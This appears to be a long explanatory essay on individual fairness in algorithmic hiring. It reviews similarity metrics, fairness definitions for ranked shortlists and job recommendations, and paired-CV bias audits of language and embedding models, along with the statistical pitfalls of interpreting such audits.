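In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022), Dorner, Peychev and colleagues asked people which texts deserved the same treatment and trained a model on the answers. They mention CV screening as a possible use but studied software that detects toxic online comments.

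They first made altered copies of real comments in which a different demographic group appeared, for example Muslims instead of Christians. They did this in three ways:

- Word replacement exchanged terms from long lists of words associated with each group.
- Style transfer used one model to find and remove the words that indicated a group, and another to fill the gaps with words about a different group.
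- GPT-3 received instructions to rewrite a comment about another group, or to correct the errors that word replacement had left.

This produced 100,000 pairs for training. Crowdworkers in the US then judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment in a pair but not the other. They could also answer that deleting one particular comment would be easier to justify, or that different treatment would be acceptable either way. In a first study, nine workers judged each of 720 pairs. The majority called different treatment unfair for 94 to 98 per cent of pairs, depending on how the researchers had made them.

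Dorner and colleagues reduced the answers to two labels, "same treatment" and "different treatment allowed". They proved that these labels can express the Lipschitz condition for a classifier that makes yes-or-no decisions without randomness, because the condition either requires the same decision for a pair or allows different ones. Software that gives match scores, however, needs actual distances.

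To save money, they had workers label only some of the pairs. In each of six rounds, they chose the 1,000 or so pairs the model was least certain about, collected one judgement for each, and trained the model further. This gave 5,490 usable labels. They then collected two more judgements on each of 500 pairs that both the worker and the model had labelled "same treatment", but whose labels seemed likely to be wrong. The majority overturned 47 per cent of these labels.

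They tested the model on 500 other pairs, with five judgements each. As with the training pairs, the question was whether the average American would consider different treatment unfair. The majority favoured the same treatment for 78.8 per cent of the pairs, so a model that always answered "same" would be right that often. On balanced accuracy, which corrects for this by giving the two labels equal weight, the best version of the model reached 66.7 per cent, against 50 for a constant answer. It correctly identified fewer than half of the pairs for which the majority accepted different treatment.

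Training a toxicity classifier on all the generated pairs still made it more consistent. Among the test pairs that people thought deserved the same treatment, the share that received it rose from 82.1 to 96.5 per cent. When the researchers first used the learned similarity model to filter out unsuitable pairs, the share was 97.4 per cent. That difference is within the margin of error, so the filtering added no clear benefit.

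To compare CVs, the method would need different pairs. Every pair here consisted of a comment and a copy altered to mention another group, so the model learned which of these pairs deserve the same treatment, but not how to compare two different people, such as Maria and Grace. The judges would have to see real pairs of candidates and the job advert, because whether two candidates deserve the same treatment depends on the vacancy.

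CVs are also much longer than these comments, which had at most 64 tokens (words or parts of words), so judges and models could easily miss an expired licence. The judges would also need to understand the job. Dorner and colleagues recommend collecting judgements from experts and the people affected, and warn that agreement might be lower for other tasks.

In one of their side experiments, which used artificial labels instead of human ones, a model had a balanced accuracy of 86.7 per cent when it read both texts together, but 67.8 per cent when it had to work from the difference between two separately calculated lists of numbers. The shortcut of comparing finished embeddings may therefore lose information that is visible when the texts are side by side.

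### What recruiters and job seekers mean by "similar"

People who work in hiring also struggle to say who is similar. For *It's the most fair thing to do*, Sarkar and Liem (2024) interviewed 17 professionals in the Netherlands about five definitions of fairness. Most rated fairness through awareness as fair, but most also thought it too theoretical to apply, and many objected that two similar people are never the same. One described a man and a woman who had each published 16 papers since their doctorates. If the woman had taken maternity leave twice, she had been much more productive in the time she worked, but the phrase "16 papers" would look the same in both CVs.

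Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, studied a system in daily use at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its database held more than 160,000 CVs. A cross-encoder scores the CVs against each advert, and recruiters see a list of suggested candidates before they begin their own search. The cross-encoder never compares one CV with another, so it gives no distance between them.

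The researchers interviewed 40 people: ten recruiters, 16 other Jobindex employees, nine job seekers and representatives of five companies. They asked what fairness in hiring meant before offering any definition. The answers "overwhelmingly corresponded to individual fairness". Interviewees usually said that anyone with the right qualifications should be treated equally, whatever their age, gender or origin.

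Kaya and Bogers combined the answers into a definition under which all qualified candidates for a job have the same probability of being shown to recruiters, being contacted or applying. In terms of the Lipschitz condition, all qualified candidates are at distance 0 from each other. A recruiter with 50 qualified candidates and time to contact 20 would have to give each of them, including the strongest, a 40 per cent chance of being contacted. The definition leaves open what makes two candidates similar, how to handle proxies, and who decides whether someone is qualified.

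The participants disagreed about this point. A sales manager at Jobindex wanted personality to count as a qualification, and an account manager wanted cultural fit to count. A manager at a small retail company described fairness in terms of "what is best for the team". But two job seekers thought only qualifications should matter, not personality or attributes such as age and gender. Some company representatives admitted they had made the mistake of hiring people because they resembled the existing team. If fit counts as a qualification, a metric could put two equally skilled nurses far apart because one has less in common with her future colleagues, and that difference may depend on age or ethnicity.

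When the interviewers asked how to check a list of 20 suggested candidates, many participants proposed group measures, such as comparing the share of women on the list with the share among qualified candidates. The sample was small and came from one agency's contacts, and only two of the nine job seekers were women, so other people might answer differently.

In a follow-up, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) compared women's chances of selection with men's over 27 months. The ratio of women's chances to men's was 0.70 for the system's top suggestions, 0.81 for candidates whom recruiters contacted after searching on their own, and 0.85 for those they contacted after looking at the suggestions first. The researchers had planned to compare qualified candidates, but for these figures they counted every CV available online as qualified, so some of the gap could reflect which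 jobs were vacant and who was trained for them. They also compared candidates within job categories, and men still had the advantage in about 85 per cent of the 87 categories. But the categories are broad enough that "Nurse and midwife", for example, would include both Maria and Joan.

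## What is similar treatment when the output is a ranked list?

Matching software can't put two nurses first in the same list, even if everyone agrees that they are equally qualified. A classifier can give any number of people the same chance of a good outcome, but a ranked list has few top places, and each candidate's position depends on everyone else's score. The Lipschitz condition therefore can't be applied to rankings without first deciding what counts as similar treatment.

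### Close scores, distant ranks

Suppose 3,000 people apply for a job and the recruiter reads only the 20 CVs with the highest scores. A tester enters a CV under a man's name, then replaces it with the same CV under a woman's name. The man's version scores 0.784 and the woman's 0.780. Seventeen other candidates score above 0.784 and 27 score between the two, so the man's version ranks 18th and the woman's 45th.

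The recruiter reads one version and never opens the other. The two versions' chances of getting onto the shortlist are 1 and 0, the largest difference possible. But a tester who compared only the scores would find a difference of 0.004 and probably call the treatment nearly the same.

How far apart the two versions rank depends on how many other candidates score between them. With one such candidate instead of 27, the ranks would be 18 and 19, and both versions would make the shortlist. In the crowded field, their scores would have to agree to within about 0.0003 to keep them within two places. If only 12 people applied, everyone would make a shortlist of 20 even with a gap of 0.1, although the gap would still show that the software responded to the name.

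If both versions get exactly the same score, replacing one with the other changes nobody's position, so the exact pair condition works for rankings. If a tester accepts scores that are "nearly the same", the replacement can change positions.

In *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021) interpret similar treatment in a ranking as similar visibility. Similar people should hold similar positions, especially near the top, because most readers consider only the first few entries, a habit called position bias.

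### Nearby ranks

When software ranks candidates for a job, the simplest version of the pair condition requires nearby positions instead of equal outcomes. Markert, Ahouzi and Debus (2022), in *Fairness in Regression*, tried to certify this instead of testing one pair at a time. *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* describes their method:

1. Train a model to predict a candidate's rank in the list.
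2. Write the similarity requirement as a mathematical constraint, so that only the protected attribute may vary.
3. Use mixed-integer linear programming, a method for optimisation problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, to find the best and worst ranks that the model could predict within that constraint.

If the best and worst ranks are close together, no change that the constraint allows can move a candidate far. Markert and colleagues used an artificial dataset and a simplified ranking system. Training the model for fairness improved the guarantee they could certify, but some of the bias they had built into the data remained. The guarantee applies to the predicted rank, which may differ from the real one if a field is unusually crowded.

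Somebody still has to decide what "nearby" means. Ranks 20 and 21 are adjacent, but with a shortlist of 20, only the first of those candidates is shortlisted. Ranks 300 and 400 are far apart, but the recruiter reads neither CV. A fixed limit on how many places can separate similar candidates is therefore too loose around the cut-off and stricter than necessary further down.

### Equal attention over time

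In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) measure the value of a position to the person who holds it. They start with a list where all the relevance scores are almost equal. The software still has to put someone first and someone last, and readers give most of their attention to the top.

They propose that each person's attention be proportional to their relevance. If a₁ and a₂ are the attention that two people receive, in views or clicks, and r₁ and r₂ are their relevance scores, then

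a₁/r₁ = a₂/r₂.

A single ranking is unlikely to give people attention in proportion to their relevance, because relevance may fall slowly down the list while attention falls quickly. Biega and colleagues therefore total each person's attention and relevance over a series of rankings, and require the ratio of the two totals to be the same for everyone.

Suppose three candidates with relevance scores of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 appear in three successive searches. The candidate ranked first gets 60 per cent of the attention, the second 30 per cent and the third 10 per cent.

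| Candidate | Total relevance | Total attention, same order each time | Total attention, rotated order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.02 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.99 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Third | 0.99 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Biega and colleagues measure unfairness by adding up the differences between attention and relevance. The total is 1.56 if the order stays the same and 0.04 if the candidates take turns at the top.

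Rotation sometimes puts a less relevant candidate above a more relevant one, so Biega and colleagues also limit the loss of ranking quality. For each new search, their method chooses the order that best corrects past differences while keeping a standard measure of ranking quality to at least a chosen share, θ, of its original value. If θ is 1, only candidates with equal scores can change places, and if θ is 0, any order is allowed. In experiments with artificial and real data, the method made attention fairer while keeping ranking quality high.

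Unlike the Lipschitz condition, this definition also requires more relevant people to get more attention, so its results depend heavily on the relevance scores. Biega and colleagues take these scores from the system itself and assume that they are proportional to true relevance. If the system underrates women, the definition gives them less attention, in exact proportion to the error. For rankings that may be biased in ways nobody can confidently correct, Biega and colleagues suggest giving everyone equal attention.

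A second difficulty is that getting attention in one search may not make up for being overlooked in another. An agency that fills similar temporary posts every week could give equally good candidates turns at the top of the list. But a nurse who ranked last for a permanent post in her own town gains little from ranking first for one 200 kilometres away.

### Two equal candidates and one place

When two candidates at distance 0 compete for a single place, the Lipschitz condition requires them to have equal chances. If one has a chance p of getting the place, the other has a chance of 1 − p, so p must be 0.5 and the place must be assigned by lottery. Any fixed rule for breaking ties, such as alphabetical order or date of application, violates the condition because it gives one candidate a chance of 1 and the other 0. Taking turns equalises their results over a series of vacancies, and if the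 employer draws lots to decide who goes first, their chances are also equal for each vacancy.

The same reasoning applies to candidates who are close but not equal. In the crowded field, the employer could use the rule that Goldberg and colleagues describe for a fixed number of places. With a multiplier of 10, the two versions of the CV would have chances of being shortlisted that differ by at most 4 percentage points, instead of 100. But some of the 20 highest scorers would no longer be certain of a place.

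Lotteries are hard to accept in hiring, partly because two equal scores may only mean that the software missed whatever distinguishes the candidates. Talking to both candidates would then be better than tossing a coin, and this is often possible at an early stage. Hiring professionals told Sarkar and Liem that early selection is mainly meant to remove clearly unsuitable people, while leaving room for promising candidates who are not the most obvious match. But a longer shortlist only moves the cut-off, so someone will still fall just below it.

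A lottery also rules out the individual assessment that EU law requires in affirmative action. *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* gives the example of an employer who passes over the candidate whom an affirmative action scheme favours, because an equally qualified rival is the sole provider for a family or has been unemployed for a long time.

A draw is also hard to check afterwards. An employer who prefers men can say that the woman was unlucky, and one result can't prove otherwise. An auditor would need a record of the odds and of how the employer drew the random number. Under the definition that Kaya and Bogers took from their Danish interviews, auditors would need such records for every vacancy with more qualified candidates than places.

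The main argument for lotteries is that something arbitrary decides between equal candidates anyway, such as the order in which a recruiter opens the files. A lottery at least gives known odds. It also differs from the draw held by the firm that picked women's names from a hat, because that firm assessed the men on merit and left only the women to chance.

### Comparing two lists of jobs

When software ranks jobs for a candidate, her treatment is the whole list she sees. A tester therefore has to compare two candidates' lists, and the result depends heavily on the method of comparison.

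In *Measuring Algorithmic Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang (2021) studied China's four largest job boards. She created 2,240 fictitious profiles in pairs that were identical except for gender, which the boards require users to state, and a first name to match it. The profiles covered 35 types of job on each board. She recorded the jobs recommended to each new profile, then had every profile apply to the top ten jobs on its list, and repeated this every two weeks.

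One of her measures, the list difference rate, goes through the two lists position by position:

list difference rate = number of positions at which the two lists show different jobs ÷ length of the lists.

The overall rate was 70.7 per cent, rising from 58.3 per cent before any applications to 86.4 per cent in the last round. When Zhang ignored the order and compared which jobs appeared, only 9.72 per cent were unique to one gender.

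Both figures can be correct because the list difference rate is very sensitive to small shifts. Suppose a man and a woman would see the same ten jobs in the same order, but the board adds a new job at the top of the woman's list. Every other job moves down one place and the last one drops off. The two lists share nine of their ten jobs but differ at every position, so the rate is 100 per cent.

Zhang also warns that the differences may come from randomness in the boards' recommendations. Comparing two identical profiles of the same gender would show how much of the 70.7 per cent has nothing to do with gender. She found that the jobs shown to men and women at the same rank did not differ significantly on average in pay, education or required experience, which suggests that much of the difference was harmless.

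However, randomness wouldn't consistently favour one gender. In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, a later analysis of the same experiment, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) found that jobs shown only to men paid 1.54 per cent more than jobs shown only to women and required about 7 per cent more experience. The jobs shown only to women more often mentioned patience, carefulness or appearance, while those shown only to men more often mentioned leadership and work under pressure. Because 87.6 per cent of the jobs were the same for both genders, the gap across all recommendations was only 0.2 per cent for pay and 0.9 per cent for experience.

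These gaps existed in the first round, before any profile had applied for a job or any recruiter had reacted to one. Zhang and Kuhn conclude that the boards must have been using the declared gender, which Chinese law permits. So the boards broke the exact pair condition, although a jobseeker would hardly have noticed the average difference in pay.

### Counting reversed pairs

Kendall's τ distance is less sensitive to small shifts. It counts the pairs of items that two lists put in opposite orders. Four jobs, A, B, C and D, form six pairs. If one person's list is A, B, C, D and another's is B, A, D, C, the lists put A and B in opposite orders, and also C and D, but the other four pairs are in the same order. The distance is 2, or 2/6 if we divide by the number of pairs.

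| Second list, compared with A, B, C, D | Reversed pairs | Kendall's τ distance ÷ 6 | List difference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | 1 | 0.17 | 50% |
| A, B, D, C | 1 | 0.17 | 50% |
| B, A, D, C | 2 | 0.33 | 100% |
| D, C, B, A | 6 | 1 | 100% |

The list difference rate is the same for the last two lists, although the last one is a complete reversal and the other only swaps neighbours. Kendall's τ distance distinguishes them, but it ignores position bias. Swapping the top two jobs counts the same as swapping the bottom two, even though a jobseeker may never scroll to the bottom of the list.

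The ordinary definition also requires both lists to contain the same items, but two people's top ten recommendations often contain different items. *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* (2026) uses an extended version that gives 1 for identical lists and −1 for lists with no items in common.

Davidopoulos, Symeonidis and Sacharidis (2025), in *Individual Fairness in Algorithmic Hiring*, use Kendall's τ distance to define ε-individual fairness for job recommendations. Similar people should get lists that are close under this distance, and ε sets how close, with a smaller value giving a stronger guarantee. Their method adjusts the lists after an ordinary recommendation system has produced them:

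1. Group people whose non-protected attributes are similar.
2. For each group, find the consensus list with the smallest total Kendall's τ distance to the members' lists. This is called a Kemeny-optimal list.
3. Use the consensus list as a template for each member's own list.

Suppose three people in a group have the lists A, B, C; B, A, C; and A, C, B. The consensus is A, B, C, which is at distance 0 from the first list and 1 from each of the others, for a total of 2. The second and third lists are at distance 2 from each other. If the maximum allowed distance ε is 2, everyone can keep their own list. If ε is 1, the second and third lists are too far apart, and one of them must be changed, for example by replacing it with the consensus. If every list is within ε/2 of the consensus, no two lists can be more than ε apart.

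Davidopoulos and colleagues report that their method can control ε in experiments. That makes similar people's lists more alike, but it doesn't guarantee that the jobs on them still suit each person. Grouping people by non-protected attributes also leaves in proxies for protected ones, so women with career breaks could end up in a different group from otherwise similar men. And two nearly identical people on either side of a group boundary get their lists from different templates.

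### When equal candidates want different jobs

Giving similar people similar lists assumes that they want similar jobs. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, show how this can hurt people whose preferences differ. In their example, a university arranges job interviews for three equally qualified students with employers X, Y and Z. One student prefers X, another Y and the third Z, perhaps because of location or working hours. The Lipschitz condition rules out giving each student their favourite, because three people at distance 0 would then get three different outcomes.

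If each employer has one interview to offer, the only way to fill all three and treat the students identically is to give each student a one-in-three chance of each interview. On average, one student gets their first choice, although all three could have had it. With 100 students who each want a different one of 100 interviews, still only one would get their first choice on average. Kim and colleagues prove that the loss can grow in proportion to the number of people or outcomes. They add that if places are unlimited, a decision-maker may give everyone what the majority prefers, which disadvantages a minority with other wishes.

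Envy-freeness, an older idea from economics, requires that nobody prefer another person's outcome to their own. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, also treat fair ranking as a fair division problem. Giving each of the three students their favourite interview is envy-free. But if a fourth student with much lower grades also wants to see X and gets no interview, she envies the student who sees X. The arrangement is then no longer envy-free, even though most people would think the difference in grades justifies it.

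Preference-informed fairness keeps the metric but allows exceptions that people would choose for themselves. For every two people i and j, there must be some alternative treatment p such that

D(p, M(j)) ≤ d(i, j)

and i likes their actual treatment, M(i), at least as much as p. In other words, i must do at least as well, by their own standards, as under some treatment that would have been close enough to j's.

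The student who gets X and the one who gets Y are at distance 0, so the only alternative close enough to the second student's treatment is a guaranteed interview with Y. The first student prefers X, so the requirement is met. The fourth student is far from the others under the metric, so almost any treatment is close enough to theirs, including no interview. Every arrangement that satisfies the Lipschitz condition or envy-freeness also satisfies this requirement, and for many kinds of preferences a computer can find the best arrangement efficiently.

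The relaxation changes nothing if everybody wants the same thing. Suppose each candidate either gets a place on a shortlist or doesn't, and all of them want one. Then neither i's nor j's chance of a place may be more than d(i, j) below the other's, which is the original Lipschitz condition. So preferences matter mainly when software recommends jobs to people, and much less when it ranks people for a job they have all applied for.

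A job board would also have to know what people want. If it infers this from their clicks and applications, it can attribute almost any difference between men's and women's lists to taste. Taste can't explain the differences on the Chinese boards, because each pair of profiles asked for the same kind of job in the same city, and the lists already differed before either profile had any clicks. Zhang and Kuhn warn that such recommendations can make men and women appear to choose stereotypical jobs when they are just seeing different ones.

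## What have tests with paired CVs found?

Researchers tested employers with paired applications long before they tested software. In a correspondence audit, they answer real job adverts with invented applications that are equally strong but signal different groups, then compare how often employers reply. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned stereotypically Black or white names to nearly 5,000 CVs and sent them in response to more than 1,300 newspaper adverts in Boston and Chicago. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black names, so a white name increased the callback rate by about 50 per cent.

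Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer different CVs and compared average callback rates, because an employer who received the same CV under two names would notice. Their results show that employers as a whole preferred white-sounding names, but not which applicants would have got a call under another name. With software, a tester can submit one CV under both names and compare the results. The pair condition applies to every pair, so it is much easier to check on software than on employers.

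Wilson and Caliskan (2024) applied the method to language models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They added names to more than 500 English CVs and used three embedding models to match them with job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly preferred white names in 85 per cent of the comparisons and Black names in 9 per cent. They preferred men's names in 52 per cent and women's in 11 per cent. These percentages are the share of comparisons with a statistically significant preference, so they don't show how large the preference was.

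In *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), Seshadri and colleagues added a comparison that many tests lack. Besides changing the group that a name signalled, they made edits that should not matter, such as changes to formatting. These edits could move candidates in the ranking about as far as a change of group did. If a candidate drops ten places after a change of name, the drop may therefore be due to instability in the software rather than bias.

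### How much do scores move when nothing changes?

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, first had four models score the same unaltered CVs seven times. The 572 CVs were real, had no names, and came from 11 occupations, each with one job description and 41 to 65 CVs. Two of the models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, write out their answers. The other two, JEV and Laya, are "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Each model answered the same questions about a candidate's skills, experience and education, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100.

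| Model | Typical variation in a CV's score | Share of the usual top five missing from a single run |
|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0 | 0% |
| JEV | 0.5 | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4 | 18.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.1 | 29.6% |

With GPT-6 Luna, nearly a third of the usual top five missed out in any one run, although nobody had edited a word.

The researchers then added one line at the top of each CV. It either stated a group, as in "Gender: Female", or gave a name that suggested one. They changed one CV at a time and left the rest of its pool unchanged. JEV scored women 0.12 points higher than men when the line stated their gender, and 0.16 points higher when it gave a name. Black candidates scored 0.20 points above white ones with a statement and 0.24 with a name. Candidates of stated African origin scored 0.37 points above those from North America, which was the largest gap. All these differences were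 statistically significant, but neither GPT model showed a significant difference for any group.

It would be a mistake to conclude that JEV is biased and GPT-6 Luna isn't. Luna's estimated advantage for women with stated gender was 0.33 points, nearly three times JEV's. It wasn't significant because Luna's scores vary so much. If a model scores each version once, random variation alone gives the average difference a margin of error of about

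1.96 × √2 × σ / √572,

where σ is the typical variation in a CV's score. The √2 is there because both versions vary. The margin is about 0.06 points for JEV and 0.48 for Luna, so the same experiment can detect an effect in JEV that it would miss in Luna. Scoring each version 16 times and averaging would cut Luna's margin to about 0.12.

Random variation matters even more when testers average the sizes of the changes and ignore their direction, because increases no longer offset decreases. If the variation follows a bell curve, two scores that Luna gives to the same CV will differ by about 4.6 points on average. A tester who swapped the names and found an average change of that size would have no evidence that the names affected the scores.

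Repeated runs aren't a sufficient baseline either, because they don't show how much edits in general change the results. Laya gives the same CV exactly the same score every time, so any change after an edit must come from the edit. Adding "Gender: Female" displaced 15.7 per cent of the top five, and adding "Gender: Male" displaced 17.6 per cent. Almost any additional line changes Laya's results, so Ul Haq and colleagues advise comparing groups with one another instead of with the unedited CV. A better baseline would be a harmless edit of similar size, such as a paraphrased sentence or a different name from the same group.

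A model can give consistent scores without being useful. On a second set of CVs, labelled by who suited the job, Laya's AUROC was 0.52, hardly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### From a small score change to a different shortlist

JEV's score differences are a fraction of a point in 100, which few recruiters would care about, but they can still matter near a shortlist's cutoff. Adding a man's name to a CV in the top five pushed it out in nine of 110 cases (8.2 per cent), against three of 110 (2.7 per cent) for a woman's name. Each of the 55 CVs in the top fives was tested with two names per gender, and so few of them dropped out that we can't be confident about the difference.

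In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in a system that ranks CVs by embedding. Language models wrote CVs without demographic details, then produced nine other versions of each with different combinations of sex, origin, age, distance from work, languages and disability. The system ranked 100 candidates for each of five jobs. The average score changed by only 0.001 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, but candidates moved by an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places.

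The researchers applied nine measures to the ten versions, which gave 90 results. They rated 86 as a pass, four as worth investigating and none as a fail. One of the four concerned movement in the ranking, and the others concerned how well the system put suitable candidates near the top. One of those three was for the neutral CVs.

The flip rate is the share of all candidates who enter or leave a top ten. It makes the change look small because it counts all 500 candidates, most of whom were far from the top ten. The highest flip rate was 3.2 per cent, below the limit of 5 per cent. That is 16 people, eight who left a top ten and eight who replaced them. There were only 50 top-ten places, so 16 per cent of them went to a different candidate.

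At the usual 5 per cent level of significance, 90 independent comparisons would produce four or five false alarms on average, even if demographic details had no effect on the software's results. Yashwant and colleagues correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are many comparisons. Three of the nine versions had significantly different shortlists before this correction, and none did afterwards.

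Two features of the study's design limit what we can conclude from the result. It included no harmless edit for comparison, so we don't know whether four or five places is more than a paraphrase would cause. The researchers also ranked each version only against other CVs of the same version, for example all 100 candidates as older women with a disability. If the software took 0.1 off every such woman's score, the average score would fall, but their order and any measure based on rank would stay the same. Because the versions are ranked separately, each fills exactly ten places per job, so selection rates can't differ between groups. The study borrows the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's, but the ratio here measures turnover in the shortlist. Changing one CV and leaving its competitors alone, as Ul Haq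 and colleagues did, is closer to what happens to a real applicant.

Whether a change in score alters a decision also depends on how near the person is to the cut-off. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, demonstrated this with census records instead of CVs. He trained a simple model to predict who earned more than $50,000 and used its predictions as a stand-in for hiring decisions. He then set sex, race and age group to a common baseline and scored everyone again. The decision changed for 8.0 per cent of people, with 0.9 per cent moving from rejection to acceptance and the rest from acceptance to rejection.

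Barach also tried to predict which decisions would change. The share of a person's score that came from protected attributes predicted this worse than chance (AUROC 0.265), because someone far below the cut-off can have a large share and be rejected either way. The size of the score change was a far better predictor (AUROC 0.963). An employer with little time for checking could therefore review the cases with the largest changes first. The 5 per cent of cases with the largest changes included 55 per cent of the people whose rejection depended on a protected attribute.

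### When opposite effects cancel out

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, show how much an average can conceal. They didn't swap names on finished CVs. Instead they generated 60,884 artificial CVs for five occupations, with names, home states, education and experience that follow US population statistics. The men and women in this simulated population therefore differ in their qualifications roughly as real men and women do. Several language models, all older than those in the November study, scored the CVs from 0 to 100. The researchers then split the effect of gender on the score into three parts:

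total effect = effect through education and experience + effect through name and address + direct effect.

The table gives the estimates for GPT-4o-mini. A positive number means men score higher. The last column adds the direct effect to the effect through name and address.

| Occupation | Total effect | 95% interval | Through education and experience | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | +1.18 | 1.05 to 1.33 | +1.59 | −0.41 |
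| Nurses | +0.23 | 0.10 to 0.37 | −0.41 | +0.64 |
| Software developers | −0.03 | −0.17 to 0.11 | +1.63 | −1.66 |
| Teachers | −0.17 | −0.27 to −0.07 | +0.39 | −0.56 |
| Construction labourers | −1.23 | −1.44 to −1.02 | −0.60 | −0.64 |

The five total effects average −0.01, even though men gain more than a point among accountants and lose more than a point among construction labourers. A tester who reported only the average would conclude that gender makes no difference. The *PNAS* study of CVs written by language models also found effects that cancelled out, although in that study women were at a disadvantage in the occupations dominated by men.

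Effects can cancel within an occupation too. The total effect for software developers is almost zero because men's education and experience raise their scores by 1.63 points and everything else lowers them by 1.66. Yu and colleagues argue that the source of a gap matters legally, since an employer may be able to justify one that comes from qualifications but not one that comes from names.

I would trust the table's last column more than the two parts it combines—

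the split between them is fragile. The CVs never state anyone's gender, so a model can learn it only from the text, mainly from the name. Nearly all the men have men's names, which leaves few cases for telling an effect of gender apart from an effect of the name. For accountants, the estimates are +2.22 for the direct effect and −2.63 for name and address. Two large effects with opposite signs may partly be a by-product of separating things that almost always occur together.

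Differences between individual CVs can also cancel out. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, tested 11 embedding models on artificial profiles of freelancers in five languages. For 669 profiles, they made a second version that differed only in grammatical gender and pronouns, so that a French "consultant expérimenté" became a "consultante expérimentée". They ranked both versions against the same competitors for 200 project descriptions and 200 short searches. With one model, Arctic Embed (m), the two versions of a French profile ranked 162 places apart on average for the project descriptions. Yet neither gender had an overall advantage, because the shifts went both ways.

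To measure direction, the researchers order all the shifts by size, number them from the smallest up, and add up the numbers separately for shifts that favour the feminine version (W₊) and the masculine one (W₋). The result is

(W₊ − W₋) / (W₊ + W₋),

which runs from −1, if every shift favours the masculine version, to 1. Suppose the feminine version gains one place in one search and two in another, and loses 100 in a third. The shifts get the numbers 1, 2 and 3, so W₊ and W₋ are both 3 and the result is 0. The opposite can happen too. In English, the model Qwen3 scored 0.98, which sounds like extreme favouritism towards women, but the average shift was less than half a place. The number has to be read together with the size of the shifts.

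For the pair condition, which gender a model favours matters less than whether it treats both versions of a profile similarly. Jouanneau and colleagues recommend Arctic Embed (v2, l) as the best compromise between accuracy and fairness, partly because it has little overall preference for either gender. But in Spanish, when at least one version of a profile reached the top ten for a project, both did so only 53 per cent of the time. In the other 47 per cent of cases, changing the grammatical gender decided whether the freelancer made the top ten.

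### Why do the studies disagree about who benefits?

| Study | What differed | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | Names, with human employers | White applicants |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Names, with embedding models | White candidates, and men more often than women |
| Ul Haq and colleagues | A stated group or a name, with JEV | Women and Black candidates, very slightly |
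| Yu and colleagues | Gender in a simulated population, with GPT-4o-mini | Men among accountants, women among construction labourers |
| Jouanneau and colleagues | Grammatical gender, with embedding models | Masculine versions, with most models in French, Spanish and German |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A name swap keeps education and experience the same, whereas they vary in the simulated population. Among accountants, GPT-4o-mini gave men higher scores overall, but the part of the difference not due to qualifications slightly favoured women, by an amount close to the margin of error. Among software developers, there was no overall gap between men and women, but the part not due to qualifications favoured women by 1.66 points, so a name swap would probably show an advantage for women.

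Ul Haq and colleagues mention recent studies in which newer models sometimes favour groups that older ones put at a disadvantage. One possible reason is that developers train chat models to avoid discriminatory answers, and some models may overcorrect. Embedding models generally don't get this training, which could explain why the studies by Wilson and Caliskan and by Jouanneau and colleagues found the older pattern. None of these studies tested that explanation.

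The choice of signal also affects the result. Stating that a candidate was Asian made no clear difference to JEV's scores, but Asian names lowered them by 0.11 points compared with white names, perhaps because a name suggests more than ethnicity. Photographs can have a much larger effect. When Yu and colleagues gave images of construction labourers' CVs to the model InternVL2-8B, men's advantage was 0.07 points without a photo and 7.16 points with one.

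Language makes a difference for a similar reason. In English, the twins in the freelancer study differed by a few pronouns at most, and no model moved them by as much as one place on average. This doesn't contradict Wilson and Caliskan, who changed names, because an English-language system could easily pass a test with pronouns and fail one with names. In French, Spanish and German, changing the gender alters many words, so some of the movement may reflect the size of the edit. A paraphrase that changed as many words would help to separate the effect of gender from the effect of edit size, but the study didn't include one. The frequent advantage for masculine versions is harder to explain by edit size alone. The matching of grammatical gender that García-Sardiña and colleagues found could explain it, if the project descriptions mostly use masculine job titles.

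Finally, studies use different baseline CVs. In the test by Yashwant and colleagues, all nine demographic versions scored slightly higher than the neutral CVs. This doesn't mean the system favours everybody, because the neutral CVs contained less text and four of the nine versions added a knowledge of English, which is a qualification for many jobs. The version that moved furthest in the ranking changed sex, age and disability together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered.

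### What does a passed test establish?

If software passes, the pair condition held within the chosen tolerance for the edits, CVs and adverts that the testers tried. A large test can support a somewhat broader claim. Suppose testers draw 572 CVs at random from an employer's applicants, swap the names, and find no change in any decision. If the decision depended on the name for a share p of applicants, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^572. That chance falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 0.5 per cent, so the testers can be fairly confident that the share is lower. Among a million applicants, that could still be up to about 5,000 people. The calculation also covers only names like those in the test and the version of the software tested, since an update could change the result.

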